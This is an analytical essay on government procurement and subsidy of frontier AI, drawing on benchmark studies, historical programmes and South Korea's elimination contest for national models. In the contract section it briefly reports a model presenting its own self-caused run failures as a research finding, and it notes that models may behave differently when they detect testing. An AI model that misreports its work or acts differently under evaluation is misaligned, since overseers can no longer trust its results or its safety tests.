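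A government can instead switch to a different model. IDA, a US defence research institute, describes how a near-substitute can restrain a weapon supplier even without a formal competition, because the armed service may buy more of another system or cancel the first if its price gets too high. Frontier models are near-substitutes for many purposes, so a government that keeps its software compatible with two or three of them gets much of the benefit of a second supplier without paying anyone to copy the first. It still has to test each model and keep its staff familiar with more than one. Switching works less well when a developer has built a model specially for one agency.

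### Can a contract specify capability?

Fixed prices, milestones and prizes all need a test that both sides accept in advance. For AI, the obvious candidate is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that a computer can usually grade. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The two models in the title lead the index, so a government that paid by the index would have paid most for two models that could not yet do the work to that standard.

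In an earlier round of the study, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the criteria they would apply to a colleague. They say benchmarks can mislead because they often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, many measure progress against older models rather than people, and developers sometimes train for the test. A contract that named a benchmark would give developers another reason to train for it.

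Some failures would be hard for an automatic grader to catch. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The two leaders in that round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this score as close to success, because an employer would reject or send back every piece of that work. Paying in proportion to the score would therefore reward work that nobody can use as it stands. Paying for each task the buyer accepts would be better, although the buyer could then refuse good work to save money unless someone independent graded it.

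Even with human grading, which model is best depends on the tasks. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index to Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but called it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Epoch AI's tasks come from the work of one research group, and a tax office or a hospital might rank the same models differently.

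A government can specify capability fairly well if it wants a system for known work. It can collect tasks from its own agencies, keep them secret until the test, and appoint graders who don't know which model produced which answer. It can't do this for abilities that no system has yet, such as making discoveries in a new field, because nobody can write the tasks or say in advance what a good answer would be.

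### Can a contract require safety?

Naudé and Dimitri expect a public buyer to require safety properties, such as limits on a system's autonomy. Whether a government can enforce such a clause depends on what the clause covers. A government can audit whether a supplier ran the agreed tests, let outside evaluators in, kept records and reported accidents. It can also measure how a model performs on a particular set of safety tests. But it most wants to know how the model will behave in use, and it can only estimate that.

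If a model passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, the government can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 passes, the model might still fail three times in 1,000, or 3,000 times a day in a system that handles a million requests a day. For the government to be equally confident of fewer than one failure a day, the model would have to pass about three million tests without a failure. These figures also assume that the tests resemble real use, but an attacker looks for requests that make the model fail, and a model might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

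A procurement contract can require safety work and a minimum test result, but requiring a system to be safe doesn't guarantee that it will be. A penalty for later harm could help, because the government can write the clause without predicting the harm. The penalty wouldn't do much against a catastrophe that cost more than the supplier could pay.

Paying for capability doesn't always draw effort away from safety. *Push or pull?* notes that in economic models where tasks are complementary, a stronger incentive for one increases effort on the others. This may hold for reliability, which customers want anyway. But preventing misuse is more often a separate expense, so a contract that pays only for capability is likely to get less misuse prevention.

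### Paying more for the safer model

A minimum standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a competition. Developers submit their models to a regulator, which bars any that fall below a safety threshold and pairs the rest at random. The safer model in each pair earns its developer a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. This is an all-pay contest, because no developer gets back what it spent on safety.

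Let p be the cost of just meeting the threshold, v the value of the bonus to a particular developer, and F(v) the chance that a rival values it less. In equilibrium, the developer spends

p + v × F(v) − (the area under F between 0 and v)

If p is 20 and developers' values for the bonus are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a developer that values the bonus at v spends 20 + v²/20. A developer that values it at 5 spends 21.25, and one that values it at 10 spends 25. With the threshold alone, both would spend 20.

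Average safety spending is 21.67, so the bonus produces 1.67 of extra spending per developer. The bonuses are worth 3.33 per developer to those who win them, twice the extra spending they produce. This may be good value if the bonus is faster approval, which could cost the government little, but not if it is cash. The government could get the same average spending without offering a bonus by raising the threshold until it cost 21.67 to meet, provided that no developer dropped out.

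Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raised spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15%, compared with a threshold that offers no bonus. They calculated these figures using assumed values for the developers. Part of the gain in participation comes from offering developers more. Frontier developers would hardly need a bonus to take part, since permission to sell a model may be worth billions to them. The better argument for the auction is that officials may not know how strict a threshold could be, and competing developers would show them what is possible.

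The auction also requires more precise measurements than a threshold does, because officials must rank the acceptable models as well as separate them from the unacceptable ones. Suppose each model faces 400 test questions, and one handles 91% of such questions safely and the other 90%. Because the choice of questions involves chance, the safer model would lose the comparison almost a third of the time. The pairing is also random, so the two safest models may be paired with each other, leaving one without a bonus. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw or paying each developer according to its rank.

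Their model assumes that a single score captures safety, that the regulator and the developers test on the same kind of data, and that more spending reliably raises the score. They support the link between cost and safety with a small fairness experiment on image classifiers trained to recognise gender. When they raised the share of training images showing a minority group from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This shows that more data can reduce one known problem. It is little evidence about problems that no one knows how to solve, where a developer could double its spending and see no improvement.

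The Future of Life Institute's safety index, which has been cited as a model of practical measurement, averages experts' assessments of areas such as privacy, resistance to attack and preparation for extreme risks. A good mark for privacy can therefore make up for a bad one for extreme risks. A government could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each area and letting developers compete only if they meet every one. Competition would still give developers a stronger reason than a fixed threshold does to train for what the test measures, so the regulator would have to keep changing the questions.

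Bornstein and colleagues also give their regulator the power to keep a model off the market. A government that is only a customer can refuse to buy an unsafe model, but the developer can still sell it to everyone else.

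## What happened when governments paid for other new technologies?

Economists have used records of government spending on many earlier technologies to estimate what the money achieved. Simply comparing funded firms with unfunded ones is misleading, because officials try to choose good firms, which would probably have done better anyway. The most reliable studies use cases where something close to chance determined which firms got the money.

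### Small grants for energy research

The US Department of Energy gives grants to firms with fewer than 500 employees through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which runs at 11 federal agencies. The department takes no shares and the firm keeps its intellectual property, so this is a subsidy. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will get money. If the budget covers two grants, the second-ranked firm gets one and the third-ranked firm doesn't, though the two are probably about equally good. If second-ranked firms do better than third-ranked firms on average over many such competitions, the grant is probably the reason.

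With this method, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that a first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports that this chance rose from 10% to 19%. A longer follow-up, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), covers more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. It found that a first grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's revenue by about 15% and its number of employees by 19%. The firm's later patents, weighted by citations from other patents, rose by about 250%.

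Larger grants had much less effect. Firms that won a first grant could apply for a second of up to $1 million, which doubled their weighted patents but had no detectable effect on revenue or jobs. Going by the averages in the report, the first grant added about 30 weighted patents and the second about 20, so a dollar spent on first grants produced roughly ten times as many. The true gap may be wider, because too few firms competed for second grants to compare narrow winners with narrow losers, and comparing all winners with all losers probably overstates the second grant's effect. Nearly 40% of first-grant winners never applied for a second, and according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary by Howell, many of these had already found venture capital.

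Howell couldn't tell whether a firm's patents came from the grant-funded research, and a patent doesn't necessarily lead to a product. The benefits were also largest for young firms. The effect on patents fell by 20% with each previous award, and according to the NBER summary, awards to larger firms that win many of them seem to displace private investment. A frontier AI developer is probably more like those firms than like a solar start-up.

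### Asking for a product or asking for ideas

The US Air Force's part of SBIR is closer to procurement, because the Air Force uses contracts and hopes to buy what the firms develop. It used to specify the product it wanted in its competitions, such as a substitute for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

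*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared winners with near misses in open and conventional SBIR competitions. Its main sample has 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won an SBIR award before. Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later military contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points, of raising venture capital by 12 points and of getting a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, although it was worth about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for an open award. It did make firms more likely to win further SBIR awards. Officials consider that outcome a failure, because the military can't use a technology until somebody buys it under another contract.

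The freedom to propose ideas seems to matter in itself. Open awards had positive effects even on firms that had earlier applied to conventional competitions, and conventional awards led to more patents when the topic was less specific. Open competitions also attracted younger firms with fewer ties to the military, which might explain part of the difference.

Howell and colleagues followed firms rather than technologies, so a later contract may have been for something unrelated to the original award. Even so, the results support open calls for AI safety research, where officials often can't specify a solution. But open awards seem to work partly because firms adapt something they are already developing for private customers, and a safety method that no private customer wants would lack that advantage.

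### Does public money replace private research?

Governments and companies may both spend more on a field because it has become promising, which makes it hard to tell whether public money attracts private money. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) address this by using changes in defence budgets, which depend a good deal on wars and threats. If the aerospace industry usually gets 20% of a country's defence R&D money and the total rises by $500 million after an attack, the predicted increase for aerospace is $100 million, whatever the state of aerospace research. Using data on industries in OECD countries and on firms in France, Moretti and his colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D raised private R&D by roughly 5%.

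Public money added to private research on average. Private R&D in the same industry also rose in other countries, which a government hoping to get ahead of foreign rivals might not welcome. The method assumes that defence budgets affect private research only through R&D funding, which is doubtful because a military build-up also leads companies to expect more sales. The method also doesn't separate contracts from grants.

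The promise of sales may distinguish R&D contracts from grants. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, matched US government contracts to 4,520 listed companies and used windfalls in agencies' budgets, among other things, to isolate the effect of the contracts. An extra $10 million in R&D contracts led a company to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on R&D. They argue that this is because a company that does well at the research stage can expect to get the production contract without competition. The companies in the study received an average of $93 million a year in later contracts and $18 million in R&D contracts.

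Investors appear to expect government R&D contracts to bring firms far more than the contracts pay. In *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues studied stock prices after news of R&D contracts from 1984 to 2015. They estimate that winning a contract was worth, on average, 19 times the most it could pay. Rogerson found similar hidden rewards in aerospace. These rewards are a powerful incentive, but the government provides them by giving up competition later.

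The incentive doesn't reach every supplier. *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca 2025, published version) finds that the extra spending is limited to early-stage research and concentrated in large firms that also do their own production. The effect has weakened as agencies have separated research contracts from production contracts. Frontier AI developers both train and sell their models, so their structure suits this incentive.

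### Contracts and grants compared directly

Few studies compare procurement and subsidies directly. The best recent one is *The Interplay between Public Procurement of Innovation and R&D Grants* (Czarnitzki and Prüfer, 2024), which uses surveys of 2,063 firms in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, from 2013 to 2021. It compares how a firm's R&D spending changed when it got a public contract that required innovation, a grant, or both. The comparison gives more weight to unfunded firms that resembled the funded ones.

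Contracts and grants raised R&D spending by about the same amount. In the basic comparison, a contract raised the logarithm of spending by 0.650 and a grant raised it by 0.646. When the calculation allows the two to interact, the increase is 0.867 for a contract alone, 0.709 for a grant alone, and 0.898 for both together. Adding a grant to a contract therefore made almost no difference, possibly because firms with contracts apply for grants for much the same projects.

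The similarity is less exact than it looks, because the margin of error on the contract's effect runs from about 0.26 to 1.04. Some firms spent nothing on R&D in some years, and because zero has no logarithm, Czarnitzki and Prüfer added €100 to every figure. Going from no spending to a small project therefore counts as an enormous increase. The spending measured may also include the public money itself. Half the firms spent no more than €150,000 a year, so the result is weak evidence about companies that build data centres.

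Spending more on research doesn't necessarily produce anything very new. *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth* (Arrieta Vidal and Zavala, 2026) found that German firms more exposed to public procurement were slightly less likely to introduce products new to the market, and earned slightly more from existing ones. This is only a correlation, but it fits the Air Force results, since a detailed contract rewards a firm for meeting the specification. Procurement can still promote innovation, according to a review described in the Stockholm School of Economics' *Can public procurement drive innovation?*, but governments have considerable trouble designing and running it well.

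### Large programmes

These studies follow thousands of mostly modest awards. A government that wants one technology that is very difficult to develop has to rely on case histories, which show how a programme worked but rarely what would have happened without it.

| Programme | Public money | Suppliers | Form of payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | Many contractors, several technical routes | Mostly costs plus a fee | Two working bomb designs in 1945 |
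| NASA commercial cargo, from 2006 | About $0.7 billion for development and $3.5 billion for the first flights | Two at a time | Fixed sums for milestones, then for deliveries | Both final suppliers reached the space station |
| NASA commercial crew, 2014 contracts | Up to $6.8 billion | Two | Fixed price | One flew astronauts in 2020, the other in 2024 |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Up to about $11 billion in early vaccine awards | Six | Advance orders, with development money for most | Two vaccines authorised within seven months |
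| F-35 alternate engine, to 2011 | About $3 billion | One, as a rival to the main supplier | Costs repaid | Cancelled before production |

### The Manhattan Project

In May 1942 the committee in charge of the US atomic bomb had four ways of making the explosive material. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it couldn't tell which was best, so it recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. When General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb needed, they said within a factor of ten, which he compared to catering for between ten and a thousand guests.

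Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, shows that pursuing several routes to an atomic bomb didn't help the Manhattan Project in the way that simple models of parallel research suggest. By the spring of 1944, the project had a design for a uranium bomb, but none of its enrichment methods worked well enough to supply the uranium. The plutonium route was producing material, but tests that spring and summer showed that the preferred bomb design, which fired one piece of material at another, would never work with plutonium, so the project had no working design for a plutonium bomb.

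The Manhattan Project recovered in two ways. The Los Alamos laboratory moved most of its staff to a back-up design, implosion, which a small group had been working on from the start. To enrich uranium, Groves revived a method the project had discarded, gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant, and fed the slightly enriched uranium it produced into the other plants. By April 1945, three processes that had begun as competing options were running in sequence.

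Groves could have one plant feed another because one buyer controlled all the routes and could see everyone's results. Three companies with their own patents and investors would have had less reason to feed each other's plants. A government that subsidises several AI developers and lets each keep its results gives up most of its ability to combine their work. It could keep some of that ability by reserving rights to the results in several contracts.

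The form of payment probably mattered little in the Manhattan Project. The government mostly repaid contractors' costs, and the chemical company DuPont built the plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The amount of money mattered more, because it let Groves, the project's director, build factories before the research was finished. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the final cost of $2.2 billion with a first estimate of about $148 million. In early 1944, congressional leaders agreed to effectively unlimited funding for the project without knowing its purpose.

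But a large budget doesn't guarantee success. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost about $4 billion a year, while US energy research cost about $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980, and most people consider the energy research less successful. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Manhattan Project had a single clear goal and one customer, the government, whereas energy research had several conflicting goals and depended on private buyers. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to support projects too uncertain for industry, closed in 1986 after energy prices fell.

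The Manhattan Project's success makes its choices look wiser than they may have been. Both bomb designs worked, so we can't tell from the outcome how close the project came to failing or how many routes would have been enough. If a bomb had been physically impossible, people might now cite the parallel factories as an example of waste.

### NASA's commercial cargo and crew programmes

NASA needed a replacement for the space shuttle, which it retired in 2011. In 2006 it agreed to pay two companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, fixed sums for reaching milestones in developing a cargo service for the International Space Station. Rocketplane Kistler couldn't raise enough private money, and NASA ended its agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million. Orbital Sciences took its place. In 2008 NASA ordered 12 flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital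 for $1.9 billion, and both companies were delivering cargo by the end of 2013.

The second supplier soon proved useful. An Orbital rocket exploded in October 2014 and a SpaceX rocket broke up in June 2015, but the companies used different rockets, so neither accident grounded both.

To choose who would carry astronauts to the International Space Station, NASA narrowed the field in stages, from five companies in 2010 to two in 2014. Boeing's fixed-price contract was worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX's up to $2.6 billion. SpaceX first carried astronauts in May 2020. Boeing's first uncrewed test flight, in 2019, failed to reach the station. Its first flight with a crew, in June 2024, had such serious thruster problems that NASA brought the capsule home empty. The two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

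The number of suppliers clearly mattered here. NASA had rated Boeing's proposal more highly in 2014, so if it had hired only one company, it would probably have chosen Boeing, which fell behind. The fixed price also protected the public, since Boeing bore losses of about $2 billion. But this protection was limited, as NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above the original prices, partly to avoid a gap in flights.

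It is harder to credit the fixed price with SpaceX's success. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing the Falcon 9 rocket in the traditional way would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX had spent around $300 million. But Boeing did much worse with more money under the same kind of contract. People who recommend "the NASA model" rarely mention Rocketplane Kistler or the X-33, an earlier programme in which NASA also shared costs with industry. In 1996 the agency chose Lockheed Martin alone to build the X-33, a test vehicle for a reusable spacecraft, and it cancelled the project in 2001 after spending about $900 million.

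NASA's Moon lander contracts show how valuable later orders can be to a supplier. As Belenzon and Cioaca describe, NASA paid three companies a total of about $1 billion in 2020 to start designing landers, then chose only SpaceX for a $2.9 billion contract in 2021 because money was short. Blue Origin offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs to stay in the competition. NASA didn't respond to the offer, but in 2022 it announced a second competition open to every US company except SpaceX. So a government may be able to keep a second supplier for less than its full cost if the supplier expects enough later business.

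### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get a Covid-19 vaccine by the following January. It backed six candidates, two for each of three technologies. Pfizer took no federal money for development but got a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Moderna got nearly $1 billion for development and then an order of about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. The government also paid for factories and production before the trials ended, much as Groves had done on the Manhattan Project.

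Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Pfizer had only an order, while Moderna had both a subsidy and an order, so the form of payment evidently didn't decide the result. But it may have decided who could take part. Pfizer could finance its own trials, and its German partner BioNTech had help from the German government, but Moderna had never brought a product to market. Clancy and colleagues describe this weakness of paying only for results.

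Candidates that used the same method also had similar results. Pfizer and Moderna both used messenger RNA, and both succeeded quickly. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca both used a modified virus, and doctors linked both vaccines to a rare kind of blood clot. AstraZeneca's was never authorised in the United States. Novavax and Sanofi both used proteins, and both were late. The six candidates therefore gave the government closer to three independent chances of success than six. If all six had used modified viruses, the government would have depended on one technology despite having six suppliers.

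Operation Warp Speed used a large budget to save time, paying for doses that might have been useless. But much of the science already existed after years of publicly funded work on messenger RNA and on related viruses, and the new virus turned out to be a fairly easy target. By then, decades of public money and many different candidates had not produced an HIV vaccine. Warp Speed shows how to speed up a technology that is nearly ready, but it is weak evidence about technologies at an earlier stage.

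### The F-35's alternate engine

Pratt & Whitney makes the engine of the F-35 fighter. From the 1990s, Congress also paid General Electric and Rolls-Royce to develop a second engine for the aircraft, so that the two engines could compete for orders. The Pentagon tried to end the project from 2006. Defence Secretary Robert Gates argued that finishing it would cost another $2.9 billion, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011, after the government had spent about $3 billion.

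Whether the second engine was worth finishing depended on future savings, because the first $3 billion could not be recovered. If the government expected to spend $30 billion on engines, competition would have had to lower the bill by almost 10% to repay $2.9 billion. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, had calculated that savings of 10 to 12% would cover the costs that then remained, and it thought earlier engine competitions showed this was achievable. The Pentagon disagreed, and the savings can't be checked because the second engine was cancelled.

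Competition didn't keep costs down while both engines were in development. By 2010 the expected cost of developing Pratt & Whitney's engine had risen by about half. The government was reimbursing both teams' costs, so a rival threatened Pratt & Whitney's future orders but not its current income. A second supplier and a fixed price may therefore work better together than either does alone.

In June 2014 a Pratt & Whitney engine caught fire and the Pentagon grounded the whole F-35 fleet, which showed the risk of relying on one engine type. With two types in service, some of the aircraft could presumably have kept flying. By 2021, dozens of F-35s were out of action for lack of a working engine. Cancelling the second engine may still have been right, because it might have had faults of its own, and two types would have needed two sets of parts and mechanics. A cancelled programme, like a famous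 success, can look too good because there are no failures to count against it.

### How is frontier AI different?

In most of these cases the government was the main customer, and often the only one, but frontier AI developers already have customers and investors worldwide. A subsidy for general capabilities is therefore more likely to pay for work that would have happened anyway, as with the larger firms in Howell's studies. An order from one government is also a weaker incentive than the Moon lander contract was for Blue Origin. The historical evidence applies better to things that private customers won't pay for, such as protection against rare catastrophes or a system that runs on classified networks, because the government is again close to being the only buyer.

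AI models also go out of date much faster than spacecraft, so Warp Speed's timetable is a better guide to buying them than NASA's. SpaceX took almost six years to carry its first astronauts under the 2014 contract, and the capsule was still useful when it arrived. A government that specified a frontier model today and received it in six years would have bought an obsolete one, since published models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

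Frontier AI differs from these earlier programmes mainly in the harm it could do to people outside the contract. A failed vaccine candidate or an unused engine wastes money but endangers few people, so adding a supplier had little downside. Adding a frontier AI project may add danger. Warp Speed also had an independent regulator that used large clinical trials as the accepted test, and the government paid Pfizer only if its vaccine passed. No comparable test exists for the safety of a frontier AI system.

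The Manhattan Project is the closest parallel, since its product was designed to be dangerous and the project harmed outsiders from the start. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, some residents had only 30 days to leave their homes to make room for it. But the government owned the factories and the bombs, so DuPont, a contractor, had nothing from the project to sell to anyone else when the war ended. A subsidised AI developer, by contrast, can offer its model to anyone unless the grant forbids it.

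## How have governments paid for frontier AI so far?

Private companies spend far more on AI than any government does. At the start of 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to invest $175–185 billion that year, and Meta $115–135 billion. Most of that money was for data centres and equipment that also serve search, advertising and cloud customers, so the totals overstate spending on frontier models. Even so, public programmes are far smaller. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), South Korea plans to put 4.7 trillion won into a frontier model from 2027. That is about $3.5 billion, or roughly one week of Alphabet's expected investment for 2026.

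A government with this sort of budget can do little to speed up or slow down Alphabet. It has more influence over developers that couldn't train a large model without help, and over what any developer supplies to the government. Most public programmes have therefore either supported smaller domestic developers or bought adapted versions of models that private investors had already paid for.

### South Korea's elimination contest

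South Korea's programme is the most informative example of subsidising several developers, because the government has tested the teams against each other and published many of the scores. When the programme began in June 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT wanted Korean teams to design and train their own foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on). The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

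Fifteen consortia applied, according to Asia Business Daily's *15 Teams Including Naver, LG, and Kakao Join the Independent AI Model*. In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to test them every six months and cut the field to four, then three, then two, so that it could compare several teams before concentrating its support.

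The five consortia were to share support worth 200 billion won, or about $150 million (The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025)). The ministry provided much of this in kind. Inven Global lists 2.8 billion won per team for acquiring and processing data, a shared pool of data worth 10 billion won, and broadcast video worth 20 billion won. The ministry also lent the teams GPUs, the chips that train AI models. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud received no GPUs in 2025 because they were renting GPUs to the government for the programme, so the state was supporting them and buying from them at the same time.

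In a separate programme, the ministry is spending 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs spread across Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, according to the OECD's entry on the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). This is about seven times the support it first promised the five teams. Naver Cloud therefore remained an important government supplier whatever happened to its model.

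### What counts as a Korean model?

The first evaluation, in January 2026, awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for a review by ten outside experts and 25 for trials by 49 specialist users, including founders of AI start-ups. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, compared with an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

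LG's benchmark results depended on what its model was measured against. It scored 14.4 out of 20 on international tests that all the teams took, but 10 out of 10 on tests specific to each team's target model, which the teams had chosen themselves. In the ministry's briefing, translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that some companies had reached 100% or more of their targets, but that a gap remained to the top frontier models. Subsidizing developers for reaching targets they chose themselves gives them a reason to choose easy ones.

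The ministry eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud. It disqualified Naver because the company's model used encoders (the parts that process video and sound) with weights taken unchanged from an existing open model. The licence allowed this, but the ministry wanted each team to start with blank weights and do the training itself, "rather than free-riding on someone else's training experience". It was paying to develop Korean expertise as well as a model, and a borrowed encoder adds little to that expertise.

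The aim is coherent, but the ministry hadn't made the limits clear enough. Naver didn't ask about the encoders in advance. It explained only after the evaluation that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were only a small part of the model. Ryu promised more specific standards for the next round, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team has done.

The ministry had planned to drop only one team, so it opened the empty place to any capable company, including the two it had just eliminated. Naver Cloud, NC AI and the internet company Kakao said they weren't considering applying. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports that many in the industry thought the risk of losing again outweighed the benefit. The place went to a start-up, Motif Technologies, and critics complained that the ministry had changed its own rules.

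### The best benchmark score finished last

In August 2026, the ministry eliminated Motif after it came last in the second evaluation, although its model had by far the best score on the main international benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China. The evaluation's total scores come from Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*.

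| Team | Index score | Total out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 | Advanced |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 | Advanced |
| Motif | 47 | 65.8 | Eliminated |

The index, which covers coding, scientific reasoning and work as an agent, counted for 25 of the 100 points. A Korean government agency's benchmark counted for 15, experts' scores for 35 and users' scores for 25. The experts assessed the technology, the development strategy and the likely effect on Korea's AI industry, and they preferred LG. Specialist users preferred SK Telecom. Ryu said Motif had lost ground on usability and practical application.

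*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) describes Motif's objection, which was partly to how the ministry converted index scores into points. The ministry divided each score by about four, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to four points. If the ministry had instead given the best model the full 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, LG would have been eliminated, with about 77.7 points to Motif's 78.9, according to a rough calculation from the published scores. Neither formula is obviously wrong. The ministry's formula scores models on an absolute scale, on which no Korean model did very well, while the alternative scores them relative to the best of the four teams.

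The ministry replied that it had settled the criteria after several consultations with the teams, and that none had objected before the evaluation. This answers the charge of bias well, though perhaps not the charge of secrecy. At first the ministry didn't name the best team in each category. According to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026), it feared a repeat of the first round, when naming the leaders had raised their reputations more than their scores justified and risked stigmatising the other teams. It released the category winners two days after the result and the total scores a week after that.

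Motif also asked whether the users knew whose model they were testing, since a famous name might have helped its rivals. *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) reports that other participants criticised Motif for attacking the evaluation while leaving questions about its own model unanswered. After suspicions that someone had tuned a model to the benchmark, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). In September the agency that runs the programme dismissed Motif's objection but put off giving detailed reasons (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각*).

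### How close did the Korean models get?

The ministry says the gap to the world's best models narrowed between the two evaluations, but on this index the three surviving models were still far from the original 95% target. Upstage reached 79% of the score of Motif, which was in tenth place, while SK Telecom reached 74% and LG 66%, so all three must have been further behind the leader. The index is only one measure, and a model with a lower score may still be useful to a Korean company that needs good Korean. But the scores mean that the programme had missed its own goal by the summer of 2026, at least for the teams it kept.

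The results support keeping several teams and being slow to pick a winner. If the ministry had given all its support to the January leader, LG, it would have backed the model that came last on the index in August. The best model on that index came from a team that wasn't among the original five. The early ranking was a poor guide to later performance, although LG may not have fallen behind as sharply as this suggests, because the January evaluation didn't use the same index.

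The subsidy's effect is harder to judge. The ministry provided each team with about 500 Nvidia B200 chips, or the equivalent, in the second half of 2025, 768 in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half. Renting 1,000 for six months costs about 40 billion won, or $30 million. That is useful to a start-up, but SK Telecom and LG could presumably have paid for it themselves. Nobody has compared the chosen teams with similar companies that narrowly missed selection, as Howell did for American energy grants, and with so few teams we would learn little from the comparison.

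### From several teams to one large project

The ministry began to doubt the design of its programme after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked whether a system of evaluation and competition from a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI was changing every three to six months. By October the government had decided to run a second, much larger programme alongside the first.

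The new frontier project would give its developer 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, costing about 3.9 trillion won, and training data worth 800 billion won. Ryu said the ministry had asked companies and experts whether giving each team a few more chips would close the gap, and that they had agreed on the need to concentrate resources. He calls matching the richest American companies unrealistic, but he said in an interview reported in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것* (안, 2026) that the project could aim for a level close to the best Chinese models.

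The companies' agreement isn't very strong evidence for concentration, because a company that hopes to join a much larger project has a reason to recommend it. The increase from 1,000 to 10,000 chips also combines pooling with a bigger budget. Pooling the three teams' chips would give one developer about 3,000. The rest come from the bigger budget, which could instead have given each team more than 3,000 of the new chips. Whether one team with 10,000 would do better depends on how quickly returns to computing power diminish and on whether frontier performance requires a minimum scale, as the earlier examples showed. Ryu evidently believes it does, and that 1,000 chips are well below that minimum.

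The government also changed how it pays. It first planned to have the two finalists of the existing contest develop the frontier model. But Bae told parliament in October that a jump from 1,000 chips per company to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry decided to hold a new open competition and buy shares instead of giving a grant (서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐*). Owning shares would let taxpayers benefit if the project makes money. It also means the Korea Development Bank has to review the investment.

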